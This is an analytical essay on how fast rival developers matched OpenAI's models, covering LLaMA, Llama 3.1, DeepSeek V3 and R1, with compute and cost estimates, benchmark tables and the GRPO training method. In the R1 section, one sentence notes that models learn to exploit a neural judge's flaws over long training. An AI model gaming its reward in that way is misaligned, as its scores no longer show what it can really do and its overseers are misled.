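Meta removed duplicate lines from the Common Crawl pages and filtered out low-quality text. It then trained a classifier to distinguish pages cited by Wikipedia from random pages, and discarded those not classified as cited. OpenAI had used a similar filter for GPT-3, and Yang blamed OPT-175B's weakness partly on Meta skipping this step and leaving in duplicates. The LLaMA paper thanks two of OPT's authors, Susan Zhang and Stephen Roller, for help with removing duplicates, so they probably passed on some of what Meta had learned from OPT.

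The most important ingredient was the amount of text per parameter. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the loss formula, found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the much larger Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5 on MMLU, compared with 60.0 for Gopher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

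LLaMA-65B is close to the rule, at 21 tokens per parameter, but LLaMA-13B has 77 and the smallest model has about 150. Meta deliberately trained the smaller models on more text than was compute-optimal, because a smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for LLaMA-13B and 2.00 for GPT-3. Using more text per parameter would therefore have been enough to bring LLaMA-13B almost level with GPT-3, and better components and cleaner text presumably account for the remaining gain. This split is rough, because DeepMind fitted the formula to its own models and Meta did not test what each component contributed. But it suggests that Meta's largest gain over GPT-3 came from a finding published in March 2022.

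### The leak, Llama 2 and the "no moat" memo

Meta planned to give the weights only to researchers who applied. On 3 March 2023, about a week after applications opened, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful model of its kind yet available to the public.

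People with very little money could now build on a model as good as GPT-3. Within weeks, university groups had turned LLaMA into the chatbots Alpaca and Vicuna by training it further on other chatbots' answers. The paper was more useful to developers who had their own chips. In April the start-up Together released RedPajama, a reconstruction of LLaMA's training text with about 1.2 trillion tokens. By June two researchers at Berkeley had used RedPajama to train OpenLLaMA from scratch, with up to 13 billion parameters, and reported scores comparable to LLaMA's on most tasks. This tiny team had replicated LLaMA in about four months, with the advantage that its developers had published nearly everything about it.

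In July 2023 Meta and Microsoft released Llama 2, which anyone could download under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) describes both the base models and the versions that Meta had trained further for conversation. Staff who left Meta also took their know-how with them. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had helped develop LLaMA, co-founded the French company Mistral AI. Its first model had about half as many parameters as the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 but beat it on every test in the survey's comparison.

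These developments led a Google engineer to argue in an internal memo that Google was losing its lead to open models rather than to OpenAI. He wrote that outsiders were doing things "with $100 and 13B params" that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on 4 May at the research firm SemiAnalysis, under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They stressed that it was one employee's opinion and said they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the engineer as Luke Sernau and reported that his memo had circulated inside Google in early April.

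The $100 did not include the cost of the model these outsiders started from. Cottier's figures imply a list price of about $3 per chip-hour, at which LLaMA-13B's final training run alone would have cost around $400,000. LLaMA-13B also did not match PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter model in Sernau's comparison. It scored 46.9 on MMLU against PaLM's 69.3, and it solved 17.8% of a set of school mathematics problems against PaLM's 56.5%.

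Later tests of Llama 2 also count against the memo. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined four benchmarks from the period into one score. The largest Llama 2 scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Open-weight developers closed that gap only with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Sernau was right that outsiders could quickly learn to build a model like GPT-3, but by then OpenAI had stronger models.

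### What developers still shared in 2025 and 2026

Most of LLaMA's architecture is still standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says all modern language models use RMSNorm, naming Llama, Mistral and Qwen. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* lists SwiGLU in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls rotary embeddings a core component of modern transformers. These papers are direct evidence only for models with published designs, since the makers of the leading closed models do not disclose theirs.

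Two things have changed, according to *The State Of LLMs 2025*, an annual review (Raschka, 2025). The leading open-weight models now use a mixture of experts, in which many small feed-forward networks replace the single large one and the model sends each token through only a few of them. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 256 experts in a layer and uses nine per token, so only 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters are active at a time. Developers have also adopted forms of attention that need less computation. With a sliding window, for example, the model compares each token with only the few thousand before it. In a text of 256,000 tokens, a window of 4,096 cuts the comparisons in a layer about thirtyfold.

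These changes spread quickly. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares ten designs from January and February 2026 and finds the same parts in many of them. Kimi K2.5 is essentially an enlarged DeepSeek V3. GLM-5 uses a form of attention that DeepSeek had introduced less than five months earlier. Nanbeige 4.1 3B, a small Chinese model, has the same components as Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. These designs fit well with Hanson's 2008 prediction that competitors would settle on an accepted design and make small variations.

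Developers have since trained models on much more text. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, lists the compute used to train recent open models, counting only active parameters. Alibaba trained Qwen3-4B on 36 trillion tokens, or 9,000 per parameter, using more compute than LLaMA-65B did. Trinity Large, from the American start-up Arcee AI, has 13 billion active parameters, the same as LLaMA-13B, but it trained on 17 times as much text and so used 17 times the compute.

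A few developers publish the whole recipe. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It published the training text, the code and saved copies of the models from each stage of training, including the later stages that turned them into reasoning models. Outsiders can trace a behaviour back to the training text behind it or rerun a single stage with one change. Other developers can see all its design choices. Olmo 3 uses three sliding-window layers for every layer of full attention, and Raschka points out that Trinity has the same ratio and window size. But training the larger Olmo 3 took only around 10²⁴ FLOP, and it did not match the best closed models of its time. Apertus 1.5 and Instella-MoE are similarly open, but no developer has documented a frontier model this fully.

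### What open-weight developers leave out

Most open-weight developers describe their architecture in detail but say much less about their data. Meta listed seven data sources and their shares for LLaMA, but within five months it was describing Llama 2's data as two trillion tokens of publicly available text, without listing the sources. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2.5 gives a total of about 15 trillion text and image tokens. A rival can copy an architecture from a diagram, but it cannot tell from a token total which pages the developer kept, how often the developer repeated them or how much of the text another model wrote.

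The training that follows pretraining is partly public. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a reinforcement-learning method for reasoning models, and Raschka lists about a dozen refinements that other groups have proposed or adopted since. Developers say less about the tasks, example answers and scoring programs they use with such methods. Many also release only the finished model, as Raschka notes, so outsiders can't easily tell what pretraining achieved and what later training added.

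These omissions matter because architecture is only one part of the work. In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, Raffel (2025) also lists pretraining data, post-training, engineering and prompt design, and thinks that many frontier developers assign this work to partly separate teams. Raschka credits much of the progress in 2025 to better post-training and to using more computation per answer. Most of Nanbeige 4.1's improvement over the previous version came from additional fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A competitor that copied every published architecture would still have had to work out much of this itself.

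## GPT-4, a frontier model with undisclosed methods

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than three weeks after Meta published LLaMA. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's scores on dozens of exams and benchmarks, but not its size, architecture, data, training method, hardware or training compute. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding these details. It confirmed only that GPT-4 was a transformer trained on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned using reinforcement learning from human feedback.

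GPT-4 is therefore a better test than GPT-3 of whether OpenAI's lead depended on secret methods, because OpenAI had published a description of GPT-3. If it did, rivals should have taken longer to match GPT-4. They took about a year, compared with 12 to 15 months for GPT-3. The comparison is rough, because far more money was going into language models by 2023, and that alone would have shortened the lag. Unpublished knowledge can also spread when staff change companies. Anthropic, the first company to clearly match GPT-4, was founded by former OpenAI staff, some of whom had worked on GPT-3.

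OpenAI did disclose one useful fact, which was that it could predict much of GPT-4's performance in advance. It trained small models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and a, b and c are constants. The formula accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. A rival who read this learned that a very large training run need not be a gamble, although OpenAI did not explain how it had made its runs so regular.

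### Who reached GPT-4's level, and when

| Model | Release | Months after GPT-4 | Version of GPT-4 in the developer's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Ultra | announced Dec 2023, public Feb 2024 | 9 to 11 | March 2023 scores, plus Google's own tests in November 2023 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | Mar 2024 | 12 | mostly March 2023 scores |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 16 | GPT-4 Turbo of January 2024, and GPT-4o |
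| DeepSeek V3 | Dec 2024 | 21 | GPT-4o of May 2024 |

The choice of version matters because OpenAI kept updating the model. The next table gives percentage scores from the developers' own papers. The settings differ somewhat between columns, and the first column's MATH and GPQA scores come from tests that others ran later in 2023.

| Test | GPT-4 (2023) | Gemini Ultra | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 (Jan 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
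|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 86.4 | 83.7 | 86.8 | 85.1 | 87.3 | 89.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.0 | 94.4 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 96.8 | 96.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 52.9 | 53.2 | 60.1 | 64.5 | 73.8 | 76.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 67.0 | 74.4 | 84.9 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 35.7 | – | 50.4 | 41.4 | 51.1 | 53.6 |

The evidence that a rival matched GPT-4 is weakest for Gemini Ultra. Google's *Gemini* (2023) reports a score of 90.0 on MMLU, against 87.3 for GPT-4, but with an unusual procedure. The model wrote out its working 32 times. If enough attempts agreed, Google counted their shared answer, and otherwise it took the model's single most likely answer without any working. In the standard test, where the model sees five examples and answers once, Ultra scored lower than GPT-4. Several of its other wins were by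 a point or less, including 74.9 to 73.9 on a new set of programming tasks that Google had kept off the web. In hands-on tests for *Claude 3* (2024), an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, Ultra also lagged behind GPT-4 Turbo in several ways.

Claude 3 Opus is a much more convincing match. The programmer Simon Willison, in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* (2024), wrote that no other model had beaten GPT-4 so consistently in the year since GPT-4's release. He was relying on Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic also acknowledged, in a footnote to *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), that researchers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo, and Opus scored slightly below the original GPT-4 on the American law school admission test, with 161 to GPT-4's 163. But Opus also did significantly better than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on WeirdML, an independent benchmark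 of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025). The replication lag for GPT-4 was thus about 12 months.

Open-weight developers took longer. On WeirdML, too, they needed more than a year to match GPT-4, with Llama 3.1 405B, though the lag for the same model differs on other tests. In Meta's own comparison, Llama beat the January 2024 GPT-4 on 14 of 16 tests and tied on one, and it beat GPT-4o on nine. Cloutier and colleagues found a larger gap in their own tests, with a composite score of 86 for Llama and 95.5 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, which makes it the first open-weight model to roughly match GPT-4o, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

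### Llama 3.1 405B: a plain design with a lot of compute

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is almost the reverse of OpenAI's report, since it describes the design and the training run at length. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. With 405 billion parameters, this gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

about 120 times GPT-3's training compute and almost 50 times that of the largest Llama 2.

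Llama 3.1 405B has nearly the same design as LLaMA. It is a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, and it has the same SwiGLU activation and rotary position embeddings. Meta lists four small modifications. Attention heads within a layer share some of their data, which saves memory. Tokens from one document cannot attend to another document in the same sequence. The vocabulary is larger, so each token covers more characters on average, and Meta adjusted the rotary embeddings to handle longer texts. Meta attributes the improvement over earlier Llama models mainly to more and better data and to greater scale.

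Meta chose this plain design deliberately. It names "managing complexity" as one of three priorities, along with data and scale, and it decided against a mixture of experts to keep training as stable as possible. It had good reason to worry about stability after the trouble with OPT-175B two years earlier. Even with this design, faulty chips interrupted the run 148 times in the period Meta logged.

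Meta made the same choice in post-training. It used supervised fine-tuning, partly on the best of several answers the model had written, and then a simple form of preference tuning. It avoided more complex reinforcement learning, which it considered less stable and harder to scale.

Meta also developed and published its own method for the kind of forecasting that OpenAI had mentioned but not explained. Its engineers trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and found the best model size for each compute budget. Extending the trend to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP suggested a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what Meta then built. To predict a benchmark score, they first used compute to estimate the probability the model would assign to the correct answers, then used older models to convert that probability into a score. On one science test,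 the forecast was only slightly too low.

The blogger Zvi, in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024), attributed Llama 3 405B's "secret sauce" to size, plenty of good data and presumably competent execution. Of these, the data is the hardest for a rival to copy. Meta did not publish the training text, though it describes its filters in detail, including one trained on Llama 2's labels of which web pages were good enough. It gives the final mixture as about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages.

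Llama's success also does not show that Meta was as efficient as OpenAI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Things that confuse me about the current AI market* (2024) gives the rumoured training compute as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 10²⁶ for Gemini Ultra. If these figures are right, Meta used about twice as much compute as OpenAI had, and Google five times as much. Both companies may have made up for methods they lacked by using more compute.

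### DeepSeek V3: less compute and more new ideas

DeepSeek V3 cannot be explained in that way. DeepSeek (2024) reports training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so its training took about

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek's training run used less than a tenth of Llama's compute and about a sixth of GPT-4's rumoured amount. It took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for export to China. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.6 million. At the speed Meta reports, Llama's run would have taken about 26 million chip-hours, or $53 million at the same price. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure became famous, but, as DeepSeek states, it excludes earlier research and experiments, which would have been a large part of the cost of finding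 a more efficient design.

The design differs from Llama's in several ways. The largest saving comes from the mixture of experts, which needs a way to spread the work evenly, because chips sit idle if the model sends most tokens to a few popular experts. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave every expert an adjustable handicap. The model picks the experts with the highest values of

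sᵢ + bᵢ,

where sᵢ measures how well expert i suits the token and bᵢ is the handicap. After each training step, the software lowers bᵢ slightly for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The handicap affects only which experts the model picks. It does not change how much weight the model gives to their outputs.

Another change, multi-head latent attention, saves memory when the model is in use. An ordinary transformer stores two long lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. DeepSeek's model stores one much shorter list and reconstructs the keys and values from it. During training, the model also learned to predict more than one token ahead, which improved its benchmark scores. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, half the length that Meta had used for OPT-175B, and wrote software that lets chips exchange data while they calculate.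 In post-training, DeepSeek used outputs from its reasoning model, R1, to improve V3's reasoning.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* credits the attention method, the changes to the mixture of experts and multi-token prediction with letting DeepSeek beat Llama with a tenth of the compute. It also estimates that better methods and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. At that rate, development would have become only about 1.6 times cheaper in the five months between the two releases. Part of the remaining difference comes from Meta's choice of a less efficient design for the sake of stability, but much of it must come from DeepSeek's own know-how, which it did not keep secret. DeepSeek had already tested and published its attention method and its form of mixture of experts in DeepSeek-V2, and other developers soon copied the V3 design.

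### A prediction from 2023

In mid-2023, the essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* assessed whose predictions in the 2008 debate had been better. Yudkowsky had expected AI to advance through a few deep insights, while Hanson had expected many small improvements. The essay sided with Hanson on this point, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways.

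Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in a comment. He thought the main difference between the two models was far more compute and the engineering needed to use it. He bet that within two or three years a system would match GPT-4's performance and compute efficiency with extremely simple source code and only "0 to 2 concrete insights" separating it from GPT-3. He reasoned that the first system to reach a new level often contains clumsy fixes, which developers remove once they understand the problem better.

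Rivals matched GPT-4's performance early, with Llama 3.1 405B doing so about a year after GPT-4's release. Llama's model code was simple, although the software for running it on 16,000 chips was not. But Llama was probably less efficient than GPT-4, since it used about twice GPT-4's rumoured compute. DeepSeek V3 was easily efficient enough but had too many new components to count as simple.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, is a better candidate. It is a dense transformer with a standard design, trained on 18 trillion tokens. Its training compute works out to 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under half of GPT-4's rumoured compute, yet Cloutier and colleagues place it "within striking distance" of GPT-4o. If the rumour about GPT-4 is roughly right, Qwen2.5-72B met Habryka's conditions on performance, efficiency and simplicity in about 15 months.

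Whether Habryka's prediction of "0 to 2" insights was right depends on what counts as an insight. Training on much more text per parameter clearly counts, and so does post-training on human preferences. Including SwiGLU, rotary embeddings and the newer forms of attention takes the total past two, though each adds little. Source code also leaves out the data, and better data may explain much of why Qwen2.5 needed so little compute. The prediction held up well as a claim about code, but is harder to judge as a claim about everything a developer has to know.

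After Llama 3.1 came out, Habryka went further and wrote that there was "no secret sauce" in that generation of models. In the same LessWrong discussion, he argued that almost any competent engineering team could build such a model if it paid for the compute, perhaps up to three times what a more complicated design would need. Others objected that Meta had used model-written training data for programming, long documents and tool use, so its post-training was less basic than he had suggested. Another reply was that a company with a major efficiency trick would not publish it, so the lack of known tricks proves little. Habryka judged Llama to be about as good as the original GPT-4 but not as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model at the time.

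### Whether the target stood still

Rivals may also have caught up because OpenAI was not trying to extend its lead. Cloutier and colleagues argue that frontier capabilities improved little beyond GPT-4 in this period because OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. The prices Willison lists support this, with GPT-4 Turbo at $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, compared with $30 and $60 for the original GPT-4. A shortage of chips does not fully explain why OpenAI did not release a much larger model. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion calculated that six months on a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Amazon had offered since July 2023, would have provided six times GPT-4's rumoured compute.

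The scores only partly support this view. On MMLU, GPT-4o scored less than three points higher than the original GPT-4. But between 2023 and May 2024, OpenAI's score rose from 67.0 to 90.2 on HumanEval and from 52.9 to 76.6 on MATH. Differences in test settings or leaked questions could explain some of this, but probably not gains of more than 20 points. OpenAI's models got better at programming and mathematics, and DeepSeek still matched GPT-4o within seven months.

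The 12-month lag is therefore good evidence that rivals could reproduce OpenAI's March 2023 capabilities without being told how, but weaker evidence that they were advancing as fast as OpenAI, because OpenAI's researchers spent part of this period on a different kind of model. OpenAI released the first version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, seven weeks after Llama 3.1 405B.

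## OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed

o1-preview was the first reasoning model on general release. Earlier models could write out steps if a user asked for them, but they rarely went back to correct a mistake. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model, o1 learned through reinforcement learning to recognise its errors, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed.

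The o1 models were much better than GPT-4o at mathematics. AIME is an exam for the strongest American high-school students, and every answer is a number, so software can mark it. OpenAI reported that on the 2024 exams GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems at the first attempt, o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full o1, which was still in preparation, solved 74.4%. It released the full o1 on 5 December and updated its safety report the same day (OpenAI, 2024). On some language tasks, however, human judges did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o.

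### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

OpenAI reported that o1's scores improve steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. Its plots show compute on a logarithmic scale, so steady improvement means that each further gain takes a multiple of the compute. OpenAI also reported that o1's AIME score rose from 74% to 83% when the model tried each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer.

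OpenAI did not say in the announcement which algorithm it used, what tasks it trained on or how much compute it needed. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, a newsletter article from early 2025, added only that team members had said they used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning.

OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning. Users saw only a summary written by a model, and Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, complained that developers had to pay for text they could not read. OpenAI gave several reasons, including user experience, the wish to monitor unaltered reasoning, and "competitive advantage". The raw reasoning would have been excellent training data for a rival. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* points out that a fairly small amount of fine-tuning on examples of reasoning can turn a base model into a competent reasoner.

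### The models that followed

| Model | Developer | Release | Months after o1-preview | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 Nov 2024 | 2.3 | closed |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 Nov 2024 | 2.5 | open |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 Dec 2024 | 3.2 | closed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 Jan 2025 | 4.3 | open |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 Jan 2025 | 4.3 | closed |
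| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 Feb 2025 | 5.4 | closed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 Mar 2025 | 6.4 | closed |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | 29 Apr 2025 | 7.5 | open |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 28 May 2025 | 8.5 | open |

After eleven weeks, Alibaba's QwQ had matched o1-preview in competition mathematics but not in science. It scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, higher than o1-preview, but only 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which o1-preview scored 73.3%. Kimi k1.5 reached 77.5% on AIME, slightly more than OpenAI had announced for the full o1.

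Google and Anthropic said little about how they trained their models. DeepSeek and Moonshot published their methods, and DeepSeek's account is more detailed, particularly in its later versions. DeepSeek expanded it for publication in *Nature* in September 2025.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), describes a first experiment called R1-Zero, which started with V3-Base, the pretrained model behind DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers and went straight to reinforcement learning. The model received a question and an instruction to write its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another, but no examples of good reasoning.

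The questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and nearly all had answers that software could check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically. A mathematical answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the known solution and 0 otherwise, while programs were run on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, depended on whether the model put its reasoning in the right section. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as a judge, because models learn to exploit a judge's flaws in long training runs.

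The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had published in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm scores each answer against the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. DeepSeek used groups of 16. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43, so

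correct answer: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ +1.73

wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ −0.58.

Training then makes the four correct answers more probable and the twelve wrong ones less probable. If 12 of the 16 had been correct, each correct answer would have scored +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so the base model has to be able to solve a problem at least occasionally.

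To turn these scores into changes to the weights, GRPO maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − βD.

The ratio ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between two limits so that a few lucky answers cannot change the model too much in one update. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of the final R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so making a correct answer more probable brings no further benefit once the ratio reaches 11. The last term, D, grows as the model drifts from a saved copy of itself, and β sets how strongly to discourage that drift. DeepSeek used a β of only 0.001 and replaced the saved copy every 400 steps, so the model could drift far over a long run.

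The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how well each answer will turn out. GRPO replaces this network with the group average, which saves memory and compute. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, carefully tuned PPO did almost as well, so GRPO mattered more for cutting costs than for improving results.

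Each training step used 512 answers to 32 questions, and DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, for about 5.3 million answers in total. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Part of the improvement came suddenly at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens.

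However, R1-Zero was hard to use because it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek built the final R1 in four further stages. The table shows the scores after each stage on AIME and on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base fine-tuned on a few thousand tidied examples of reasoning | 59.0 | 71.7 |
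| Dev2 | more reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, mostly correct answers sampled during the project | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 |

The four extra stages added less than two points on AIME. They made R1 a usable product, but R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained by a much simpler method, already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability.

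### R1's scores beside o1's

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the December version of o1. They took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because they had trouble using its service from mainland China. They also included DeepSeek V3 in the comparison because it shares R1's base model.

| Test | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 (Dec 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
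| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DROP (reading) | 91.6 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces (contest rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
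| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

Each model scores higher on five of the ten tests. Most of the differences are small, but o1 is far ahead on obscure facts and clearly better at editing code. Epoch AI thought o1 was probably a little better overall, since developers tend to publish comparisons that favor their own models.

Leaked test questions do not seem to explain R1's success. The 2025 AIME took place after R1's release, and R1 solved 75% of it, against 80% for o1. R1 also did well on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. On 24 January 2025, it shared first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini model in the site's rankings adjusted for length and formatting.

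### What R1 cost

The *Nature* version gave the cost of R1's training for the first time. At $2 per chip-hour, the figures were:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

This figure covers turning an existing base model into a reasoning model. It leaves out salaries, earlier trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, failed approaches and the base model itself, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The omitted costs could be large, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments rather than final training runs.

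Epoch AI puts R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's at 4 × 10²⁵, but calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the later training. On these assumptions, the tenfold difference comes mostly from the base models, V3-Base and GPT-4o, and is almost no evidence of whether DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was more efficient than OpenAI's.

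Prices are an even worse guide to efficiency. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60, but Epoch AI attributes most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

### Four months or eight and a half

Estimates of how long open-weight developers took to match o1 differ by a factor of two. One way to measure the lag is to count the time between a closed model first reaching a benchmark score and an open-weight model reaching the same score. On 20 January 2025, R1 passed several scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach on 12 September 2024, so by this measure the lag was 4.3 months.

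Cloutier and colleagues instead use their combined score. By that measure, the original R1 was 12.1 points behind o1-preview, and DeepSeek matched o1-preview 8.5 months after its release with an updated version, R1-0528.

The methods give different results because R1 beat o1-preview by 35 points on AIME but scored slightly lower on GPQA Diamond (71.5 against 73.3) and MMLU (90.8 against 92.3). A method that treats each benchmark separately counts R1's success in mathematics immediately, while weaker results elsewhere can delay a match on a combined score. The lag also depends on the starting date. OpenAI released the full o1 twelve weeks after the preview, and counting from then gives less than seven weeks to R1 and less than six months to R1-0528.

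For mathematics and contest programming, 4.3 months is the better figure, and if anything it is too long, since QwQ had already passed o1-preview on AIME in November. For general ability, the longer estimate is more cautious. In January 2025, Epoch AI guessed from the quality of V3 that DeepSeek's software efficiency was about six months behind that of the leading American labs, a figure between the two estimates.

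People also disagree about whether R1 was useful. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely too strong, since people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by September 2025, although downloads do not show what they did with it. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that R1 was among the best models for balancing ability and cost on a test of scientific data analysis.

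### What let rivals move so fast

Strong base models were probably the most important factor. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but their answers grew longer and repetitive without meaningful improvement on AIME. The method began to work with a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba and with DeepSeek's own larger models. Results still depended heavily on the base model. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the Alibaba model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, which was built on a larger DeepSeek model. Epoch AI concludes that most of the difficulty was in getting a good, cheap and fast base model. The companies that had spent 2023 and 2024 catching up with GPT-4 already had such a model or would soon have one.

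Much of the necessary research was also public. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that models solve more problems when prompted to write out their steps. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026) trace the idea of spending more computation on each decision back to programs that played poker and Go.

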